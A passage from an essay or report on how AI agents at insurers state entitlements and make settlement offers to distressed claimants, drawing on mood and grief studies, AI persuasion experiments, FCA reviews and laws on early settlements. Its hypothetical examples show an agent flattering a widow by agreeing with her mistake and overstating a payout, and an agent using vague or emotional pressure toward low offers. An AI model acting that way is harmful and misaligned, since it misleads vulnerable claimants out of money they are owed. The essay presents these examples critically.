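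The cause was a faulty search, which NS&I does not attribute to AI. But an AI agent that relied on the same search would have given families the same incomplete total, probably in a more confident tone. Taking figures only from the record keeps an agent from inventing them, but the claimant can still be given a wrong total if the record has gaps. A better search also takes time. After NS&I introduced more thorough checks in January 2026, its response times lengthened to eight weeks in the spring and early summer, and it brought in 100 extra staff. It now aims to respond within 14 days. A payer can limit the harm from slow checks by paying out the accounts it has found while it looks for others.

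### The duty to mention unclaimed benefits

Some rules already require payers to volunteer information. California's claims regulations require an insurer to tell its policyholder or beneficiary about all benefits, cover and time limits that may apply to the claim. The UK's rules are vaguer, requiring insurers to give policyholders reasonable guidance to help them claim. Neither does much for someone like the driver with the hurt neck, who is claiming from another motorist's insurer and needs to find out from someone else what she can ask for.

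A long list of possible benefits can also do harm, because it may hide the one payment a widow needs this week or raise her hopes of money she won't get. The agent should compare the claims record with the conditions of each benefit and mention only the benefits that apply or might apply. On the phone, it can start with the most urgent and leave the rest for the letter. If a benefit depends on a fact missing from the record, the agent should ask the claimant. For example, asking a flooded family "Did you have to throw away any food?" is more useful to them than an explanation of freezer cover.

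### A procedure for stating what the payer owes

An agent could go through the following steps each time a claimant asks what she will get.

1. Take every amount, date, term and decision from the policy and the claims record. Separate software should do the arithmetic and block any message containing a figure or decision that the record doesn't support. It would have stopped the email about storm damage.
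2. Say which records the search covered, and whether anyone is still looking elsewhere.
3. Separate what the payer has accepted, what it has not decided and what it has refused. For an undecided item, give the missing fact and the date of the next update. For a refusal, which a person should have made, give the reason and the policy clause.
4. List benefits that may apply even though the claimant hasn't asked about them.
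5. Send the same information in writing that day, so that the claimant has her own record and can show it to someone else.
6. Explain how to complain. In the UK, a policyholder who has complained to the insurer can go to the free Financial Ombudsman Service if she rejects its final answer or has waited eight weeks without one. In the United States, she can complain to her state's insurance department.

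Once software has established the facts, a model can make the wording more sympathetic, and the software can check the figures and decisions again before the message goes out. Ibrahim and colleagues prepared their training data in a similar way, by rewriting finished replies and checking a sample of 50 against the originals. The errors they measured occurred later, when the trained models had to state facts and sound warm at the same time.

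### One question, two answers

Suppose a man has died after a fall. His life policy pays £60,000 on death and another £20,000 if the death was an accident. The coroner has not yet decided whether it was. His widow asks the insurer's AI agent, "He always said it would pay double for an accident. That's right, isn't it? I don't know how I'll manage the mortgage."

A poor answer would be: "I'm so sorry, I can only imagine how hard this is. Yes, he made sure you'd be looked after. With the accident cover you'll have £120,000, so please don't worry about the mortgage."

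The agent has accepted her mistake, treated an open question as settled and overstated the most she could receive by £40,000. She may now decide to keep a house she can't afford. The agent has also failed to mention anything she didn't ask about.

A good answer would be, "I'm sorry about your husband's death. We've agreed to pay you £60,000. The policy doesn't pay double for an accident, but it could pay another £20,000. We can't decide that until the coroner reports, so I can't promise it. If the funeral bill is due soon, we can pay up to £5,000 of the £60,000 early. I'll send you all this in writing today, including how to complain if you disagree."

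The letter could set out the position as follows.

| Item | Position | Amount | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death benefit | Accepted | £60,000 | Up to £5,000 available early for the funeral |
| Premium taken after the death | Accepted | £38 | You didn't claim this, but we owe it to you |
| Accident benefit | Undecided | £20,000 if we accept it | We need the coroner's finding and will write again by 15 January |
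| Hospital benefit | Refused | Nothing | Clause 9 requires a stay of three nights, and our record shows one |
| Other policies | Still searching | Not known | We have checked life insurance but not pensions |

The widow can rely on a total of £60,038. The letter should give that figure without adding the £20,000 to it. She can also correct the record if her husband in fact spent three nights in hospital, which she could not do if the insurer had told her only the total.

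## Making an offer: sympathy, information and pressure

The widow's £60,000 was a fixed sum, so her insurer only had to state it and pay. After a fire, a flood or an injury, the payer has to propose a figure, and the claimant has to decide whether to take it. People who favour sympathetic agents argue that an upset claimant understands an offer better when someone explains it patiently, while critics argue that the same patience makes her accept less money.

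### Four ways kindness could cost money

Suppose an insurer offers a claimant £9,000 for the contents of her burnt flat, but she would get £12,000 if she checked the figures. An agent's kindness could cost her the other £3,000. If the agent has been right about the hotel and the emergency payment, she may assume it is right about the furniture too, and never ask how the insurer valued it. She may also be grateful that the agent found her a room at midnight, and feel it would be rude to argue over the price of a sofa.

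She may want the claim to end, because each conversation takes her back through the list of what burned, and accepting the offer stops the conversations. Or she may be impatient, because when life is going badly, money today can look much better than a larger sum in three months. Either motive would affect her even if the agent were cold. A brusque agent might make her even keener to finish, so removing the sympathy would not remove the risk.

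### Sadness and the cost of waiting

Psychologists have tested impatience more directly than the other three. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, Lerner, Li and Weber (2013) made some participants sad and left others in a neutral mood, then gave everyone choices between less money now and more money later. To avoid a three-month wait, the median sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the median neutral one. A claimant in a neutral mood might accept £8,000 today instead of £10,000 in three months. If the study's percentages held for claims, a sad claimant would accept between £5,280 and £6,960.

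Lerner and colleagues also found that sadness made people want something immediately but didn't make them more impatient in general. A sad claimant would therefore find "we can pay you today" more tempting than an offer to pay in June instead of July. Disgust didn't have this effect, so feeling bad doesn't explain the result by itself.

A later experiment confirmed only part of this. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Does sadness bring myopia*, showed 81 Chinese students a sad film clip and 89 others a clip about penguins. The sad students chose the immediate money more often, but their discount rate, which measures how quickly money loses value to a person as payment is delayed, did not change. The immediate sums were only 2 or 6 yuan and the delays three or seven days, much smaller and shorter than in a decision about a house.

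Thinking about death can make people more patient about money. In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, Kelley and Schmeichel (2015) asked 118 people to think about either their own death or dental pain. Those who thought about death would give up $50 now for $66.67 in three months, while the others wanted $72.84. Thinking about your own death is very different from losing a husband, but the result is a reason not to assume that everyone affected by a death will take the first offer.

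Gratitude seems to increase patience too. In *Gratitude*, DeSteno, Li and colleagues (2014) had 75 students write for five minutes about something that made them grateful, something that made them happy, or an ordinary day. The average grateful student wanted $63 immediately to give up $85 in three months, while the average student in the other groups wanted only $55. An agent that earned a claimant's gratitude might make her more willing to wait for a proper valuation. But DeSteno and colleagues also cite experiments in which grateful people accepted a loss to themselves in order to cooperate, and a claimant could do that by not arguing with an offer.

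These experiments induced moods with a film clip or a few minutes of thinking or writing. Grief can last for months and bring numbness, yearning and anger as well as sadness. Grieving people also tend to have bills due. A widow who accepts less money because her mortgage is due on Friday may be making a sensible choice given the money she has, and calming her down would not change that.

The closest evidence on real grief is from Maccallum and Bonanno (2015). *Economics of losing a loved one* studied 75 Americans one to three years after the death of a parent, partner or sibling. Participants made hypothetical choices between money now and $14 or $100 after a delay of a day to a year. Those with worse symptoms of prolonged grief, in which intense yearning and distress persist, were more willing to accept less money to get it sooner. Each person was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means they valued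 delayed money as much as money now. For the $100 choices, the 21 people who met the criteria for a diagnosis averaged 0.49, and the other 54 averaged 0.69.

This study cannot show that grief causes impatience. The impatient people may have been impatient before the death, or money troubles may have worsened both their grief and their willingness to wait. The study also had no comparison group of people who had not lost anyone. However, it found in an exploratory analysis that impatience went with difficulty trusting people, which complicates the case against kindness. Someone who distrusts her insurer may take £9,000 today because she doubts that it will pay the rest, and an agent she could rely on would help her wait for the full amount.

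Neither these studies nor the experiments on apologies and AI described below tested bereaved people who were claiming money. The direction of the effect in a real claim is uncertain, and its size is unknown.

### Apologies and the same offer

Many injured people want an apology as well as compensation. Robbennolt (2024), in *Apologies and Law*, reviews evidence that some claimants will not discuss a settlement until they get one. In 2003 she tested how an apology affects people's responses to a settlement offer by asking 145 university staff to imagine that a speeding cyclist had knocked them down and broken their arm, which needed surgery. The cyclist offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Some participants read that the cyclist did not apologize, some that she said she was sorry they were hurt, and some that she said she was sorry and that the accident was entirely her fault.

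| What the cyclist said | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apology | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Sympathy only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Sympathy and an admission of fault | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

Sympathy alone didn't persuade more people to accept the offer and mostly made them unsure. More people accepted after a full apology, but each of these three groups had only about twenty people, and the difference between a full apology and none fell just short of statistical significance. The remaining participants read versions that varied whether a court could hear the apology as evidence, which made no clear difference to their decisions.

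Robbennolt then ran a larger version with 361 people, varying how badly the cyclist had hurt them and how clearly she was to blame. This time the apology had no significant effect on whether people accepted the offer. A full apology still improved their opinion of the cyclist, and there were signs that sympathy alone could backfire when she was clearly at fault or the injury was serious.

Apologies may have more influence on how much people ask for. Robbennolt (2006), in *Apologies and Settlement Levers*, studied this using another imaginary injury case. According to the Illinois News Bureau, more than 550 people took part, and apologies generally reduced their financial demands, especially when the other side accepted blame. Her later review reports that American lawyers who evaluated an apology to a client instead raised their targets and their minimum figure, probably because they saw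 an admission they could use. A claimant with a lawyer therefore has some protection against an apology that comes with a low offer.

Evidence from real cases is harder to interpret. Many US states have passed laws that stop some apologies from counting as evidence of fault, partly to encourage settlements. *Why do apology laws fail* (2021) cites research in which such laws led to fewer out-of-court settlements and more trials. But these laws may encourage apologies that are cautious and carry little risk, so we can't infer from this research how a sincere apology would affect settlement.

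An insurer's AI agent will usually offer sympathy without admitting fault, since the insurer may still be disputing who caused the accident. On Robbennolt's evidence, such sympathy would not lead the driver with the hurt neck to take a poor offer, and might make her hesitate. The greater danger is an agent that accepts blame on the motorist's behalf and then proposes a low figure. In the 2003 experiment, people rated how well the same sum made up for their injury at 3.55 out of 5 after a full apology, compared with 2.52 without one. The apology may have been worth something to some of them, but it would not have paid for physiotherapy. Nobody in these experiments received an apology from a machine, and people value sympathy from AI less, which suggests that such an apology would have less effect.

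### What AI adds

AI models can now persuade people better than trained professionals can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI models shifted opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had averaged eight hours of paid preparation. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

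The last experiment is closer to an insurance offer because participants had to part with money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But a claimant asked to give up part of a claim has more reason to be suspicious than a donor who chooses to be generous.

The AI models' advantage came from the amount of information they gave. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI advantage was larger with people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4), and most claimants know very little about valuing a loss.

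Pressure from an AI agent may therefore look like thorough help. If a claimant questions a £9,000 offer, the agent could immediately and courteously explain depreciation, policy limits and second-hand prices, making a dozen points she cannot check. Shorter replies would reduce the agent's advantage. A voice agent already loses some of it, since 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud, but the experiments covered only text, so they are not evidence that phone calls are safe.

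Training an agent to be warm also risks making it agree with users' mistakes. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested were more likely to do this than the originals. A claimant might say, "The carpet was ten years old, so I suppose it wasn't worth much." If her policy pays for a new carpet, an agent that agrees with her could cost her several hundred pounds.

Emotion also affects bargaining between AI agents, which will matter more as claimants start using their own agents. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) instructed AI buyers and sellers to show particular emotions while haggling over 350 real products. Happy buyers reached a deal in 28.9% of negotiations and angry buyers in only 0.4%. These rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations. When they reached a deal, fearful buyers got 17.4% off the retail price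 and happy buyers got 10.1% off.

Happy buyers did no worse than buyers with no assigned emotion, who got only 8.6% off. No people took part, and the models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, are several generations old. For now, a claimant's agent should leave its client's anger out of the negotiation unless tests show that the anger helps.

### Cash offers and abandoned claims in the UK

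Insurers can make poor offers without AI. The FCA's *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025) examined 15 home insurers and 8 travel insurers, concentrating on complex and expensive claims. Many of the home insurers paid all or part of such claims as cash settlements instead of arranging repairs or replacements.

One insurer offered cash to a vulnerable customer after a house fire, but the FCA thought the customer would probably have benefited more from the insurer's own support and services. A customer who takes cash has to find a builder, agree on the work, check it and deal with anything that goes wrong, perhaps while living in a hotel. Another insurer overused cash settlements after telling customers that repairs through its supplier involved long waits. The FCA called this information "imprecise", though it did not say that the insurer had invented the waits. It worried that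 people had chosen cash because they thought it was quicker, whether or not it suited them.

Four of the 15 home insurers had no criteria for deciding when cash was appropriate, and two of those four promoted it as a core part of their claims strategy. Four did not appear to consider customers' vulnerability when settling in cash. Five did little or no monitoring of their cash settlements. The FCA was concerned that some firms might be choosing cash mainly to contain costs. It also warned of legal risks when a cash sum reflects a contractor discount that the insurer can get but the customer cannot, though it did not say how many firms had made such offers.

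Cash can also be the kinder choice. The FCA praised an early settlement that let a customer buy another home when returning to the damaged one would have been wrong for them. One insurer sends customers who take cash a list of the repairs needed, so they can get a proper quote. Another says it will reopen the claim if customers have trouble with the work.

The review also found that the 15 insurers paid 32% of the 118,890 storm claims they received in 2024. They rejected 49%, and customers dropped the other 19%, about 22,600 claims. At five firms, more than a quarter of customers dropped their claims. The FCA found that most of the rejected and dropped claims failed for valid reasons under the policy. Insurers typically rejected claims because the damage came from wear and tear, the loss was smaller than the excess (the part the customer pays), or the wind was too weak to count as a storm.

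The 19% therefore doesn't measure how many people insurers pressured into giving up. But if even one in ten of the dropped claims was valid, more than 2,200 households went without money they were due. An AI agent that takes the first call could raise or lower that number by how it describes the chances of success. Insurers should record why each caller dropped their claim, and have someone check a sample of those claims against the policy.

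The FCA followed up the review with individual firms. Its *Response to Which?’s super-complaint* (December 2025), which answered a formal complaint from the consumer organisation Which?, reported two enforcement investigations. The FCA was also asking 13 of the 15 home insurers to look back at how they had handled storm claims, cash settlements or both.

In a survey reported in the same document, only 4.4% of people who had recently made a general insurance claim said they had to haggle for a suitable payment, and another 4.4% were unhappy with the settlement they got. Like complaints data, these figures miss people who don't know they were underpaid. The FCA had separately secured £200 million for 270,000 motorists whom insurers had underpaid for stolen or written-off cars, an average of about £740 each.

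### A £40,000 repair

After a fire, local builders might quote a householder £40,000 to repair her roof and kitchen. The insurer's contractor would do the same work for £32,000, a discount it gives because the insurer sends it hundreds of jobs a year. If the insurer offers her £32,000 in cash, it can truthfully say that this is what it would pay for the repair, but she would be £8,000 short.

Waiting times change the sums. Suppose the contractor can't start for nine months, her own builder can start in two, and the insurer pays £1,500 a month for a rented flat until the work begins. The table leaves out the excess and the rent during the repairs, which are the same in each case.

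| Offer | Payment for the work | Rent before the work starts | Insurer's total cost | Householder's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair by the insurer's contractor | £32,000 | £13,500 | £45,500 | None |
| Cash at the contractor's price | £32,000 | £3,000 | £35,000 | £8,000 |
| Cash at full value | £40,000 | £3,000 | £43,000 | None |

Paying cash at full value benefits both sides, because the insurer saves £2,500 compared with its own repair and the work starts seven months sooner. Paying cash at the contractor's price of £32,000 saves the insurer £10,500, but £8,000 of that comes from the householder. On cost alone, the insurer would choose the £32,000 offer, even though the full-value offer is already better than the repair.

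If a customer turns down a repair, some home policies limit the cash payment to what the repair would have cost the insurer. That limit is reasonable when the insurer's contractor could start next week and the customer would rather use her cousin. It is much harder to defend when the insurer was the one to suggest cash, or when its contractor is too busy to offer her a practical repair.

A householder who trusts a sympathetic agent may accept an offer before she has asked a builder for a quote, and so miss the £8,000 gap. Someone at the insurer should set and approve both options, and the agent should explain them together. It might say: "Our builder can start in about nine months, and you'd pay only your excess. Or we can pay cash based on your builder's £40,000 quote, and you'd arrange the work yourself. I'll send you the list of repairs so you can check that the quote covers everything.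 If your builder finds more fire damage, we'll reopen the claim."

### Three rules for telling help from pressure

An insurer could use three rules to check how its agent presents an offer:

1. The amount does not depend on the claimant's distress.
2. Every reason the agent gives is true and relevant to her decision.
3. The words would still work if the claimant learned why the insurer had chosen them.

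The rule about the amount applies to the offer itself, and the other two apply to what the agent says, as in these examples from a conversation about cash after a fire.

| What the agent might say | Help or pressure? |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry about the fire." | Help, or at least courtesy. Knowing that the insurer asked for it would not mislead her. |
| "Our builder's first free date is 4 September." | Help, if the booking system shows that date. |
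| "There are very long waits for repairs at the moment." | Pressure. The claim is too vague for her to compare with another builder's date. |
| "Most families in your position take the cash." | Pressure. It may be true, but other families' choices don't tell her what her roof will cost. |
| "If you accept today, you can put all this behind you." | Pressure. It would stop working if she saw an instruction to mention closure to upset callers. |
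| "We can pay £3,000 today without affecting the rest of your claim." | Help, if the records and the paperwork bear it out. |

The rule should be that distress never reduces the amount offered, and may increase it only where the policy, the law or an open discretion allows. A strict ban on letting distress affect the amount would cause trouble in an injury claim that includes psychological harm. It would also forbid a practice the FCA has praised, in which an insurer's policy encouraged staff to look for ways to pay claims and to use discretion beyond the strict policy terms where appropriate, particularly for customers in vulnerable situations. An insurer can check that it follows the rule with matched-pair tests, which run the same claim twice and change only the claimant's emotional state.

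Even if everything the agent says is true and relevant, it should not give only one side. In the £40,000 example, it could list six accurate advantages of cash and leave out that no local builder will do the job for £32,000. Because much of AI's persuasive power comes from how much it says, the agent should state the strongest reason against accepting as plainly as the strongest reason in favour, and keep both short.

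The rule about purpose is hard to apply to fraud checks. An agent may ask a claimant twice, in different words, when she last saw a missing ring. She might be annoyed to learn that the repetition was a test, and the test would work less well if she knew. The insurer could still defend the test openly, since its general terms can say that it checks claims for consistency, but it could not openly defend a rule to mention closure whenever a caller cries. If the insurer must keep the purpose of a particular question secret, it should be willing to publish the general practice.

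Even with these changes, the rules do not guarantee a fair sum. An insurer could offer every householder £32,000, whether they were calm or distressed, and explain honestly where the figure came from. It would put no special pressure on anyone, but they would still be £8,000 short. The valuation has to be right before it makes sense to ask whether the agent presented it fairly.

### The payer's case

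Insurers have good reasons not to pay whatever a claimant asks. Some people invent losses, and many more overstate them. If distress could only raise a payment, a few people would learn to sound distressed. The storm figures partly support the insurers, since most claims that failed did so for valid reasons.

But a low offer is a poor defence against fraud. If an insurer takes 20% off every claim, it still pays fraudsters 80% of losses they made up, and it underpays honest claimants by a fifth. Asking for a receipt or sending a surveyor is a better way to tell honest claims from fraudulent ones. An insurer that suspects fraud should investigate and give a decision, rather than use the agent to persuade the claimant to accept less.

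Paying claimants more would also raise other policyholders' premiums. Suppose 10,000 householders a year accept cash settlements that are £8,000 too low. Paying them in full would cost insurers another £80 million a year, which would add about £3.60 to the annual premium on each of the roughly 22 million home insurance policies the FCA counts in the UK. The real number of low settlements is unknown and could be much higher or lower. Still, people buy insurance to spread this kind of loss, and most would probably rather pay a few pounds more than risk an £8,000 shortfall after a fire.

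The insurers' best argument is that a claimant may reasonably prefer a certain sum now to months of surveys and letters, and an agent that helped her get it would be doing her a service. Whether she should accept less money in return depends on what is still in doubt. Suppose the driver with the hurt neck has a 60% chance of proving that the other motorist ran the light, which would make her claim worth £20,000. On average the claim is worth £12,000, so an offer of about that much today is fair, and accepting it also spares her the stress of a dispute. An offer of £7,000, made because she has mentioned that her rent is overdue, exploits her need for money.

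The discount for uncertainty should therefore be the same whether or not the claimant has savings. If the insurer accepts that it owes a sum, there is no uncertainty to justify a discount, and it can give the claimant an early end to the matter by paying that sum.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers

EU law already bans some of the worst conduct. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits several AI practices, including two that could arise in a claims conversation. One is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other is exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

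Both bans apply only if a system has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Persuasion alone does not meet this test. The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques also requires the system to appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they choose something they would not otherwise have chosen.

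If an agent persuades the householder to take £32,000 by telling her the wait for repairs is two years, when it is really two months, there is a strong case that the ban on deception applies. The insurer would probably argue that a loss of £8,000 is not significant harm, and the answer may depend on whether she can still afford to finish the roof. The words "or the effect" matter for agents that learn from results, because an insurer could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody meant to distort her choice. It might still argue that a technique the software learned by itself was not "purposefully" manipulative.

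Article 5 does not list grief as a vulnerability. A bereaved claimant might qualify because she is elderly, disabled or in severe financial difficulty, but a well-off widow of 50 would have to rely on the ban on manipulation. Article 5 also does not require an insurer to offer full value, explain both sides of a choice or mention that a builder will charge more. It does not cover a human adjuster who uses the same tactics without AI. It also does not normally protect a householder in Britain dealing with a British insurer's agent. That householder has to rely on the Consumer Duty and the UK's other rules on claims.

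## When to make an offer and when to wait

A fair offer can still do harm if it comes at the wrong time. Ten days after the crash, the driver with the hurt neck doesn't know whether it will heal in a month or trouble her for years. A family whose house has flooded may not have found the damp behind the plaster. If they settle now, they will be guessing at part of their loss. But if the payer waits until the full loss is clear, people have to cover a funeral, rent or urgent repairs with money they may not have, and someone who has run out of money may accept almost any offer. AI agents make it easier to offer too early, because they can take the first report and propose a figure in the same call.

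### Medical evidence before a whiplash offer

In England and Wales, an insurer may not offer to settle a whiplash claim until it has seen medical evidence of the injury. Section 6 of the *Civil Liability Act 2018*, fully in force since 31 May 2021, bans regulated firms from inviting, offering, making or accepting a settlement payment before then. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Whiplash reforms mean change to our rules* explains that the ban applies to lawyers as well as firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority. The ban applies only if both people were using motor vehicles, according to the SRA's *Whiplash reforms and cyclists* (2021), so it doesn't cover a claim by a cyclist hit by a car.

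The ban covers only compensation for pain, suffering and lost enjoyment of life. The insurer can therefore pay for the driver's door straight away while it waits for a report on her neck. If its agent breaks the rule by offering her £500 for the injury and she accepts, the settlement still binds her. The breach is not a crime and she can't sue over it, so she depends on the regulator to act.

*Whiplash reform summary of changes*, from the law firm DWF, explains that reformers thought offers without a medical report encouraged people to claim. Protecting shocked people was not the main purpose, but the rule suits injured people anyway because it ties the offer to a fact about the injury instead of a date. The rule could also leave a client without an adviser just when she has made a mistake. In Legal Futures' *“Terminate your retainer” if client accepts pre-med whiplash offer*, the barrister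 Nicholas Truelove warns that a lawyer whose client accepts an early offer against advice would have to stop acting for her. The ban on inviting offers would also stop a regulated British version of Mighty's agent from demanding a whiplash settlement before the medical report arrived.

### The 45-day rule after air accidents

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1136* bars lawyers and possible defendants from making an "unsolicited communication concerning a potential action for personal injury or wrongful death" to a person injured in an air accident, or to a victim's relative, before the 45th day after the accident. In 2000, Congress raised the period from 30 days to 45. The rule covers accidents involving airlines that fly between states or abroad, and crashes of foreign airlines in the United States.

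The text does not mention settlement offers, but an airline would struggle to argue that an offer to settle a death claim did not concern that claim. The airline can still help families in other ways, such as paying for hotels and travel, and relatives can raise the subject of compensation themselves. If a father calls an airline's AI agent to ask about his daughter's luggage, the agent should not bring up what the airline might pay for her death unless he raises it.

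Congress seems to have assumed that people in the first weeks of grief can decide to seek help but can't easily turn away someone who wants their signature or business. Kreindler's *The No Solicitation Rule in the Internet Age*, from a firm that represents crash victims, credits the no-solicitation rule with giving families some time to adjust and reports fines after two crashes. It also says lawyers can reach families through an intermediary without breaking the rule. New York has a similar 30-day rule for injury and death claims in general. According to Kreindler's *Solicitation in Aviation Cases*, the state also limits lawyers' use of "interactive computer-accessed communication" to approach strangers, a term that would probably cover a law firm's chatbot.

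### Cancelling a release

Several US states allow an early settlement but let the injured person back out of it. The Maryland Code's *Release or settlement of claim by injured individual* (2015) lets someone who signs a release within 30 days of an injury, without a lawyer, cancel it within 60 days of signing. The Code of Virginia's *Release of liability; right of rescission* (1999) also covers releases signed within 30 days of an injury, but allows cancellation only until midnight on the third business day after signing. Virginia does require the release to carry a conspicuous notice of this right, which few people would otherwise know about.

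The Utah Code's *Release or settlement of personal injury claim* (2008) applies to releases signed within 15 days of the injury or before the person first leaves hospital. The Idaho Legislature's *Release for personal injury* (1961) also covers releases signed in the first 15 days but gives people a year to change their minds. Suppose the driver has no lawyer, never went to hospital and signed a release ten days after the crash.

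| State | Last day she can cancel | If her neck gets worse six weeks after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Day 70 | She can cancel |
| Virginia | Third business day after signing | Too late |
| Utah | Day 15 | Too late |
| Idaho | About day 375 | She can cancel |

If she had signed on day 31, she could not use any of the four laws. Maryland, Virginia and Utah also require her to return the money, which she can't do if she has spent it on rent. The right is therefore weakest for people who signed because they were short of cash. The Utah Code's *Release, settlement, or statement by injured person* (2026) also removes the right if the person signed a statement of willingness to settle at least five days before the release. An insurer could apparently collect that statement on day two and the release on day seven.

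Other states restrict negotiating a release or using one in court. Connecticut General Statutes' *Release by injured person voidable if obtained within fifteen days* forbids the other side to negotiate a release for 15 days. Maryland bars the other side from negotiating with hospital patients for 15 days. Maine Revised Statutes' *Settlements or releases from injured persons* generally keeps a release out of evidence if a hospital patient gave it within 30 days of the injury.

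### Fact sheets and reopened claims in Australia

Australian insurers can make early cash offers if they explain them. Since January 2022, an insurer that offers cash when the customer could choose something else, such as a repair, has had to provide a Cash Settlement Fact Sheet. ASIC's *Beyond the payout* lists the sheet's contents, including the options, the sum insured, a breakdown of the offer, the customer's review rights and a suggestion to consider independent advice.

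The regulator, ASIC, makes an exception for emergencies. An insurer can pay up to 5,000 Australian dollars before sending the fact sheet if the customer has asked for immediate help and the insurer makes the offer within 42 days of the event. The limit used to be 14 days, but ASIC extended it after insurers pointed out that people may not manage to claim so soon after a catastrophe. ASIC (2022) also lets insurers withhold the fact sheet if sending it could expose someone to family violence.

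The fact sheet depends on people being able to judge an offer shortly after a disaster if they have the right information. ASIC tested how well this works by reviewing claims from Cyclone Jasper, which hit Far North Queensland in December 2023. All five insurers it examined issued the fact sheets. But 52% of cash offers were based on a single quote, and 73% of those quotes came from the insurer's preferred supplier. Nearly four in ten cash offers therefore used one price that the customer might not be able to get. Three insurers let customers change their minds after accepting, but did not tell them this at the time.

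In one case, a customer asked the builder that had given the insurer its quote to do the work for that amount. The builder refused because it had quoted the insurer 40% below its costs. After a complaint, the insurer raised the offer by 16.5% and added 20% for contingencies. If the work would normally cost A$50,000, the first offer would have been A$30,000 and the improved one about A$42,000 at most, which is still too little.

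Australia's insurance code also gives customers 12 months to ask for a review if the insurer finalises their property claim within a month of a declared catastrophe, even if they have signed a release. The insurer must tell them about this in writing. Unlike most of the American laws, the code does not require them to return the money first. But the rule does not help someone whose claim closed in week six, before the damp appeared.

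Insurers are now rewriting the code. The Insurance Council of Australia's *Redrafted General Insurance Code of Practice* (2026) would give home building customers who took cash 20 business days to choose a repair instead, and another 40 to return the money. They could also ask for a review of the amount within 12 months if they had received less than the policy limit and could show that it wouldn't cover the repairs. This would help the family whose damp appeared late. However, the draft's only counterpart to the old right to reopen a claim is a promise to have catastrophe plans, so a customer who claimed for furniture might be worse off.

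The Consumer Action Law Centre (2026) listed cash settlements among the problems the draft addressed too weakly or not at all. According to the Insurance Council of Australia's *General Insurance Code of Practice*, the industry sent a strengthened version to ASIC on 22 October 2026. If ASIC approves it, customers will be able to enforce most of the code as part of their insurance contracts.

### How long should a payer wait?

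None of these periods appears to come from research on how long shock affects judgement. Maryland's was five days until 2007, when a bill changed it to 30. *Torts* (2007), a briefing on the bill by the Maryland Department of Legislative Services, estimates the extra work for the courts but gives no reason for the new number. The research on sadness and grief doesn't supply one either, because it covers moods that lasted minutes and losses at least a year old.

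The better argument for waiting is that more is known about the loss later. Six weeks may do little for a widow's grief, but in that time people can find out whether an injured neck is healing or a wet wall is drying out. The final offer should therefore wait for an event, such as a medical report, a survey of the dried house or a quote from a builder who will do the work. A short minimum period is still a useful safeguard, because a regulator can check a date more easily than the quality of a survey. A minimum period makes no sense for an undisputed life policy, because nobody learns anything new about the amount by waiting.

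### The price of impatience

Suppose an insurer offers a householder £20,000 today for damage that would bring her £26,000 in six months, after a proper survey. By accepting, she gives up 30% on top of the £20,000 to avoid a half-year wait. The equivalent annual interest rate is:

annual rate = (later sum ÷ sum now)^(12 ÷ months of waiting) − 1

Here that is 1.3² − 1, or 69%. If she needs only £5,000 to get through the six months, borrowing it at 25% a year would cost her about £590, compared with the £6,000 she loses by settling. An advance of £5,000 from the insurer would cost her nothing. If the insurer could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, the advance would cost it about £123.

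The calculation assumes that the £26,000 is certain. If she has less than about a 77% chance of getting it, and would otherwise get nothing, the £20,000 is worth more on average. The rate also depends heavily on the delay. If the survey and the argument would take two years instead of six months, the same choice implies a rate of only 14%, less than many credit cards charge. An insurer can therefore make a low offer look reasonable by slowing down the alternative.

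### When delay suits the payer

Advice to take your time is usually kind, but a payer can profit from the delay. For many years, some US life insurers opened what the industry calls a retained asset account for the beneficiary and sent her a book of drafts that looked like a chequebook, instead of a cheque for the full amount. She could withdraw everything with a single draft. Until she did, the insurer kept the money among its own investments, paid her interest and kept whatever it earned above that. Insurers presented the account as a safe place for the money while the family decided what to do.

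In 2010, Bloomberg reported that insurers held at least $28 billion in these accounts, including money due to the families of dead soldiers. If a widow leaves $400,000 untouched for a year, and the insurer earns 4.5% on it and pays her 0.5%, the insurer keeps $16,000. She may also believe the money is in a bank, but federal deposit insurance doesn't cover it.

Insurers had a reasonable defence. The money earned interest from the first day, unlike an uncashed cheque, and beneficiaries could withdraw all of it at any time. State guarantee funds offered some protection if the insurer failed. A newly bereaved person with a large cheque may also attract salesmen and needy relatives. US appeals courts have reached different results on whether opening an account counts as paying, depending partly on what the policy promised. State regulators responded by calling for clearer disclosure.

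The defence is weak because a widow can take her time just as well with the money in her own bank. An insurer that only wanted to spare her a decision could pay it there and advise her not to invest it yet. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that tells a claimant, "There's no hurry, the money is safe with us." That may be true, but the agent should first ask where she wants the money, with an ordinary bank transfer as the default. If she prefers to leave it with the insurer, the agent should tell her the interest rate and who would cover the loss if the insurer failed.

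An insurer earns a return on any claim it hasn't paid, so it can profit from delay even without a special account. It also benefits when some British families wait months for a term insurance payout, even if nobody at the company intends it. Paying interest from the date of the death or loss would remove most of that benefit.

### A procedure for timing an offer

A payer can combine the useful parts of these laws in a few steps.

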